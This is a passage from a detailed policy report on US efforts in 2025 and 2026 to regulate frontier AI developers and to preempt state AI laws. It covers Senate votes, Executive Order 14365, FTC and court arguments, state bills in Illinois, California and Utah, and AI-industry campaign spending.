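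In the last days of June, Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. They agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children and performers. Critics objected that the pause could still block these laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision.

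The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Even Cruz voted to remove it (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the bill as a whole, voted to keep it. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise by then, so the vote was on the ten-year version. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

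### Why senators who wanted preemption voted to strip it

The count was close until the last night. The Senate had 53 Republicans, so if every Democrat backed the amendment to remove the moratorium, it needed four Republican votes to pass. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents of the moratorium that evening, one fewer than needed. Once Cruz could not keep the other Republicans behind the moratorium, voting for it would have gained a senator nothing and given election opponents material for campaign advertisements about children and deepfakes. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) cites a Politico report that Cruz, visibly frustrated, urged the Senate to remove the provision.

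Many of the 99 senators supported preemption on other terms. Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025) defended the states' right to act only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell also wanted a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) explains that other Republicans thought their states had useful AI laws or feared for the internet grants. Cruz claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had reason to exaggerate, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the pause, also said that hours earlier the pause had looked like it might survive.

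The debate also had little to do with frontier models. The state laws that senators defended dealt with deepfakes, robocalls, performers' voices and children's safety. No state had yet enacted a frontier statute. The RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, and SB 53 still lacked its main duties, which Wiener added a week after the vote. Adding them would have been nearly pointless if the House's ban had passed, which may explain his timing, but the report from Newsom's working group is an equally good explanation.

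The episode revealed resistance to removing state laws without replacing them. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. A federal statute with real protections for children could divide this broad coalition. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

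### The defence bill

Companies had a practical reason to keep trying to block state laws. Altman had told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, later counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws had nothing to do with frontier models, so SB 53 is a small part of the patchwork the companies describe.

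In November 2025 Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a federal standard, either alone or in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so members find it hard to vote against it over an unrelated provision they dislike. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led a late push to add preemption of state AI laws to the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

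The attempt to add the measure to the defence bill never reached a vote. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that supporters were looking elsewhere, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed including it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and so some Democratic support.

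### What Trump could do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later, on 11 December 2025. In it he described a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" as an obstacle to American dominance in AI and directed several agencies to act against state laws.

The president's order could not displace state AI laws by itself, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler opposes the policy, but the law is settled on this point. Each part of the order needs a court, an agency with statutory powers or Congress to give it effect.

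| Part of Executive Order 14365 | What it needs to displace a state law | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | A court ruling | Joined xAI's suit against Colorado; no ruling; now part of a larger body |
| Loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | A state's choice to give way | No reported loss of money by a state |
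| FTC policy statement on preemption | A court that accepts the FTC's theory | A proposal, not yet final |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a disclosure standard | A valid regulation | No reported standard |
| Recommended federal legislation | An act of Congress | A White House framework in March 2026; no statute |

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026. The order made challenging state AI laws its "sole responsibility", and its known court work concerns Colorado. That autumn her successor, Todd Blanche, folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force also coordinates prosecutions of foreign hackers and fraudsters who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task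 Force* (2026) notes that it keeps responsibility for the department's civil litigation on AI, so lawsuits against states remain possible, though they are now one of its many tasks.

The broadband condition revived, without a vote, much of what the Senate had removed in July. It applies to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Federal courts generally require Congress to authorize a grant condition, state it clearly before states accept the money, and relate it to the grant's purpose. A state that lost funds could argue that Congress had considered a similar condition and rejected it. The administration could reply that the broadband statute gives officials some discretion over leftover money. No court has settled the question, and the threat of losing funds may still influence a state that wants the money and expects years of litigation.

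Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, mentions only suits over Colorado's law in its review of the administration's campaign. There is no known federal suit against SB 53, although it has been in force since January, or the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect.

One reason may be that federal lawyers have few grounds for a challenge. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but the federal government has no binding rule on frontier safety that SB 53 could contradict. The administration has weakened its best argument for overriding the states by keeping federal regulation light. The Federal Communications Commission could try to issue a rule, but its powers concern communications, and Congress has never clearly given it authority over AI developers.

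### The FTC's proposed statement

Trump also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission missed that deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. FTC (2026), which announced the proposal, uses Colorado's law as its example.

The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. In its view, AI companies promise users, at least implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly skews those answers for ideological reasons deceives its users. The FTC argues that if a state law pushes a company to do this, the company cannot obey both state and federal law, and the state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

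The last step is the weakest, because a company could satisfy both governments by openly telling users how it had adjusted its model. The commission accepts that truthful disclosure can remove the deception, though it wants the disclosure to be prominent and lasting, according to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption* (2026). Moriarty (2026) goes further in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, arguing that the commission never makes a meaningful case for preemption. He reads most of the statement as a broad claim of federal power to police what companies say about their own models.

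The policy statement was still a proposal in late November, and it would create no new legal duties by itself, as Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains. It is also poorly suited to blocking frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents, and neither requires them to change a model's answers. California's law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what Section 5 already does. The commission does not object to limits that prevent cyberattacks, one of the dangers that frontier frameworks address.

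### Colorado's retreat

Opponents of state AI laws have come closest to succeeding in Colorado, but the state's AI act is not a frontier law. The original 2024 act, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent discrimination rather than catastrophe, and it covered "high-risk" systems that helped make important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and healthcare. It could apply to a small company that bought software to sort job applicants, but might not apply to a developer training a very large model for other purposes.

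The act was in trouble well before the federal government attacked it. Industry criticized it, and efforts to amend it in the 2025 session stalled. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, called a special session that August, which only postponed the law from February to June 2026. He then set up a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

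Federal pressure came during those negotiations. Trump singled out Colorado's act in his December order. xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April 2026. Enforcement stopped while the case was pending, but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that this was because a new bill was likely to replace the act, not because of the merits of the case. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

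The new act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing civil rights law instead. Companies no longer have to keep a risk management policy or assess a system's impact before using it. They must tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision and, if the decision is unfavourable, let them correct errors in their data and ask for a human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, though companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. EPIC complained that the state had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

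It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to this. LexBlog attributes the final two-week rush to both the approaching June deadline and "escalating federal headwinds". The working group, the industry's complaints and the governor's doubts all came before the order, so Colorado would probably have weakened its act anyway. The lawsuits may have helped those who wanted to weaken it most, since the state could end the dispute by rewriting the law and could lose more by defending it.

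Langehennig warns in *Why Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law with a transparency requirement* that the federal government might challenge the new law too. About seven weeks after Polis signed it, the FTC proposed treating it as raising many of the same concerns as the original. A state that weakens its law to avoid a federal challenge may still be sued.

### The constitutional arguments

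A company or the Justice Department could still challenge a frontier statute under the Constitution, without relying on any federal AI rule. The two most likely grounds are interstate commerce and free speech.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer that, even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits of its law justify. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so California and New York rules affect products built and used in Texas. If many states wrote conflicting rules, the strictest would in practice govern the whole country.

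Defenders of state AI laws can point to *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs bred in cruelly small spaces. Although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, the justices rejected the idea that a law's effects elsewhere make it almost automatically invalid. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat local and outside developers alike. They mostly ask large developers for documents that most already produce, and a company can comply with both by following the stricter of the two. But the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so a more burdensome law might fare worse. For example, a state ban on releasing a dangerous model, like those in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, would in practice stop most developers from releasing it anywhere in the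 United States.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and a frontier framework is a public document that the state forces a company to write on a subject where experts disagree. Opponents could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court saw these reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects. A company might say the same about having to explain which catastrophic risks it takes seriously.

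The usual reply comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which lets states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Whether a company uses outside testers and how it protects its model weights are facts about its operations. A report that someone stole a model and people died resembles the accident reports that airlines and chemical plants file. Summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend because they involve judgement about events that have never happened. A court could therefore strike down the public assessments while leaving incident reports and whistleblower protection in place.

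A ban on release would also raise the question of whether publishing a model is protected speech. In its comments on the FTC's proposal, the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) noted that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models but not others, which suggests that courts would have to look at particular uses. Neither of the state laws enacted so far requires courts to decide whether publishing a model is protected.

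### Have threats changed what states pass?

The frontier statutes have survived so far, but few people have had a reason to challenge them in court. No large developer registered opposition to SB 53, and its maximum fine is less than the cost of a serious constitutional case. A company that sued would also have to explain publicly why it objected to describing its safety practices. Stronger laws would give companies more to gain from suing and judges more to object to, so the survival of two disclosure laws is weak evidence that a release ban or a licensing rule would last.

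If federal threats worked mainly by frightening legislators, sponsors would weaken bills or never introduce them, which outsiders can rarely observe. The White House has applied such pressure directly, for instance by writing to oppose a frontier bill in Utah. But states were retreating from AI regulation before Trump's order. Utah and Texas softened AI laws or bills in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that March, calling it "burdensome".

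Other states enacted AI laws despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order. In May 2026, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it. According to Arnold & Porter, the law includes whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, one of the few duties that states have imposed on those companies since the order.

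## What happened to the state frontier bills of 2026, and did industry money decide it?

Trump's December 2025 order did not stop state legislators from writing frontier bills. Early in the 2026 session, IAPP found proposals aimed at catastrophic risk in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Illinois enacted a law that goes further than California's or New York's. The White House opposed the bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and all three failed or were narrowed. The same year, political groups funded largely by AI investors and executives spent more than $110 million on the midterm elections, which raises the suspicion that money decided which bills survived.

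### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the House voted 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 for the bill on 27 May.

Most of the act repeats the California and New York laws, including their thresholds for computation and revenue. It follows New York on the reporting deadline, registration and the size of fines, and California on whistleblower protection.

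Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains a new requirement that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must report any material departure from the act and the reasons for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

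Illinois requires an audit by someone with access to the developer's internal records. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53, so the state relies mostly on whistleblowers. But, as in California, the Illinois law largely lets the company decide what its framework contains, so a developer that promises little can still pass its audit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel in December that legislators first had to define what an AI audit would measure. Schruers represents companies that prefer a single national standard, but his point is fair.

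The audit and framework duties also start late, on 1 January 2028, a year after the registration and whistleblower duties and almost eighteen months after Pritzker signed the act. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The act also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds that its standards are substantially equivalent.

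Developers release the same models in every state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national compliance standard. On that view, Illinois has in effect made audits a national requirement for large developers that operate there.

### California writes rules for auditors

Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment on 9 September 2026 and said that the scale of the technology required "sustained action from every level of government" (MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026)).

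SB 813, by the Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, independence from the companies they assess and handling of conflicts of interest. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering.

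Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) expressly does not require a company to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit before developing or deploying an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework "voluntary". AB 1405 imposes its requirements on the auditors. SB 813 does offer developers one inducement to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

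Legislators weakened both bills before passing them. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have taken effect in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, according to the versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

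The California laws may still make the Illinois audits more credible. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to find auditors, and California will be setting standards for the same small profession. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

### The Utah bill that the White House called "unfixable"

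Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. It used much the same thresholds as SB 53. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their large chatbots, a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report incidents to the state, and whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not require audits or give the state power to stop a release.

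A House committee approved the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 5 February the House "circled" it, Utah's term for postponing a bill on the floor. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that the letter gave no legal rationale, and that officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

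The list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill never left the House, which sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and formally ended it on 6 March. Some accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's, wrongly say that it died in the Senate. The vote was put off a week before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused the delay. But Axios' source said that by 15 February White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so they may have started before the vote was put off.

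House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state legislating on national security, and promised to keep studying the proposal (Cabrera, 2026, in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). The House passed Fiefia's narrower bill on chatbots that simulate relationships. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, had argued that states should protect children from AI, but is not known to have taken a position on HB 286. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that favoured the bill, blamed the White House memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

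Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for defying the White House. On 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though nobody has shown that AI decided the race. He told the December panel that he would bring the bill back and that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits.

### Other bills that stalled

In Nebraska and Tennessee, Republican sponsors kept their bills alive by dropping the frontier provisions. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports that both bills originally mirrored the California and New York laws. The Tennessee sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, told a committee on 7 April that he had deleted parts of his bill because of a call from the White House that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and now covered "only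 chatbots". Nebraska legislators narrowed their bill in the same way.

A governor's support may not be enough to pass a state AI law. In Florida, Ron DeSantis backed an AI Bill of Rights, which was not a frontier bill but met the same resistance. It passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). The Senate passed a version again in a special session, and the House let that die too, according to LexBlog. In March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump, objecting that officials were pressing their colleagues to abandon AI bills.

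Elsewhere, bills stalled without any known intervention. In Michigan, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill in 2025 that combined published safety plans with whistleblower protection and outside audits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text. Neither is known to have become law. Most bills in any legislature fail from neglect, so these two are weak evidence of organized opposition.

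Unlike Utah, Connecticut attached frontier rules to a broader bill. Its legislators had twice failed to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to the startup group Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), they succeeded with SB 5 after narrowing it, and the version that Lamont signed in May covers frontier developers, chatbots and children's safety.

### Who paid for the campaigns

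A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one opposed to strict AI rules, launched in August 2025. It reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $25.2 million and spent $13.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, and had $51.1 million left (Leading the Future, 2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses the same filings, puts the group's total receipts by the end of that quarter at $75.5 million, of which four people gave $75 million. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

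Leading the Future passes money to separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors (Citation Needed). The network's filings therefore show only a minimum for its resources. They also exclude Meta, which set up its own committees in 2025 to support candidates for state office.

The opposing network, Public First, also relies on AI money. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, stipulating that neither gift could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). The restriction has limited effect on the network as a whole, because a group whose advocacy is already funded can raise other money for campaigns. By the end of June, Public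 First Action said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

Public First, which wanted stricter regulation, outspent Leading the Future. By the November elections it had spent more than $63 million by its own count, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit republished as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

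### The race against Alex Bores

Both networks concentrated on Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Other counts are higher, probably because they include different committees. Bloomberg reports $15 million for him and $8 million against. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, AInauten's summary of The Verge's reporting, gives $19.26 million for and $8.15 million against.

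On 23 June, the day Fiefia won in Utah, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 to 39.1 percent. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but its spending is only one possible reason he did. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. The result is weak evidence of how voters see AI regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too.

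The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Bloomberg reports that Brockman dropped plans to donate another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The networks' success rates are hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when Bloomberg reported, with two races uncalled. But many of them held safe seats. Public First backed 17, and ten won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a legislator who had promoted Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's network also lost a Senate race in South Carolina, in a year when Democrats did well nationally. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a linked committee spent $4.8 million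 on that race.

### Did the money decide the bills?

There is little sign that campaign money directly decided any state bill. The two networks spent mainly on races for Congress, whose members do not vote on state laws. Bores lost three months after New York settled the final text of the RAISE Act. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores for writing a similar law, so the threat of being targeted did not deter legislators there. In Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, the known pressure came from the White House.

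A winning candidate may also ignore the wishes of the groups that paid for his advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Money may have worked less directly. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz have given large sums to Republican campaigns, and the White House has taken the position on state laws that Leading the Future's donors prefer. Donors may have bought influence in Washington that the White House then used in Utah, but the evidence fits equally well with an administration that opposed state AI laws anyway and attracted donors who agreed. Lobbying in state capitols, which campaign filings do not record, could also matter more than elections. Bloomberg notes that blocking or diluting a bill is much easier than passing one, so access to a few legislators in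 key positions can matter more than winning a race.

### Industry consent or weak content?

The table compares the main bills of 2026 with the three from earlier years. "Unclear" means the large developers' position is not publicly established.

| Bill | Strictness | Large developers | Governor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | High: release ban, duty of care, audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Vetoed | Failed |
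| California SB 53 (2025) | Low: publication and incident reports | Anthropic in favour; none registered against | Signed | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | High as passed: release ban | Technology companies lobbied against | Demanded a rewrite | Law without the ban |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Low: whistleblower protection and other duties | Unclear; a trade group asked for a veto | Signed | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Medium: as SB 53, plus annual audits | Unclear; no known campaign against it | Signed | Law; audits from 2028 |
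| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Very low for developers: audits stay voluntary | Unclear | Signed | Law |
| Utah HB 286 | Low: publication and incident reports | Unclear | No known position | Died in the House after White House opposition |
| Nebraska LB 1083, Tennessee SB 2171 | Low: similar to SB 53 | Unclear | No known position | Reduced to chatbots after White House pressure |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Medium: publication and audits | Unclear | No known position | Not known to have passed |

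The clearest pattern is that no state has enacted a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Newsom vetoed one bill that contained such a power, and Hochul had it taken out of the other. But HB 286, a milder bill, also failed, even though it would have required roughly what California already required.

Industry consent is about as good an explanation of the earlier cases. The bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed failed, and the one that no large developer registered against became law. SB 53 and Connecticut's law both passed over the objections of trade associations, so those groups have less power to stop a bill than large developers do.

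For 2026 alone, party explains more than either. All the frontier laws enacted that year came from states with Democratic governors, and the White House's known targets were all in Republican states. But a Democratic governor had earlier vetoed SB 1047, and the Massachusetts bill has not passed even though Democrats control the state government.

It is hard to tell whether industry consent or a bill's content decided its fate, because companies consent more readily to bills that ask little of them. Sponsors also soften bills in response to objections, as Wiener did in 2025, so the final text partly reflects what the industry would accept. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a strict bill that the large developers supported, or a mild one that they fought in public. Illinois's bill comes closest to the first, but its audits may not have seemed very strict to companies that agreed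 to hire external auditors under the White House accord a few months later. Utah's bill would be an example of the second if developers had asked the White House to intervene, but there is no public evidence that they did. There are few bills to compare, and governors, parties and federal pressure differ from state to state, so either explanation can be made to fit.

Fiefia's next attempt may provide a little more evidence. If he adds compulsory audits, the large developers support him, and the White House intervenes again, that would show that industry consent is not enough in a Republican state.

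## Why has Congress passed no frontier AI statute?

Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier developers since 2023, but by early December 2026 no such bill appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Members disagree most about what should happen to state laws once a federal one exists. Public opinion does not explain the lack of a vote. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

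### Licensing and testing proposals, 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee where Altman suggested licences in May 2023. That September they published a one-page framework under which an independent federal body would license companies building advanced general-purpose models. The plan never reached a vote. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bipartisan bill to create a federal office that would guard against extreme risks from frontier models, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

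Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer above a computing threshold would have to submit its models to the programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In May 2026 Hawley was still defending the bill as "pretty modest", and Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that Trump and Ted Cruz were content to let the companies police themselves. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally handle such a bill.

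When Blumenthal and Hawley began work on federal AI legislation, no state had a frontier law for Congress to displace. By 2026 several states had such laws, and companies wanted relief from them. Sponsors of federal rules could then offer to displace those laws if the industry accepted federal duties.

### The White House framework and the June draft

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had also called for federal legislation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC, the privacy group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed it, but warned that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The framework was a set of recommendations, so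 Congress still had to write a bill that could attract Democratic votes.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It offered companies a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people used the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

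In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft would also protect whistleblowers. The audits and publication duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them, so safety advocates would be giving up permanent state laws for a temporary federal one.

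The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups, supported the draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed it, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country lose its lead over China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

Most of the opposition concerned the freeze. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against a freeze in Trahan's home state. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also objected. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. They had reason to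 worry, because it is hard to separate developing a model from using it. For example, a state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm governs use, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply.

Some Republicans objected too. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, signed the letter and later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

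The draft also covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed a part of it. Its drafters therefore split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Science Committee approved its share in July, but by 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Those bills dealt with matters such as research and education, while the safety rules went into a separate bill.

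### What the FRONTIER Act would require

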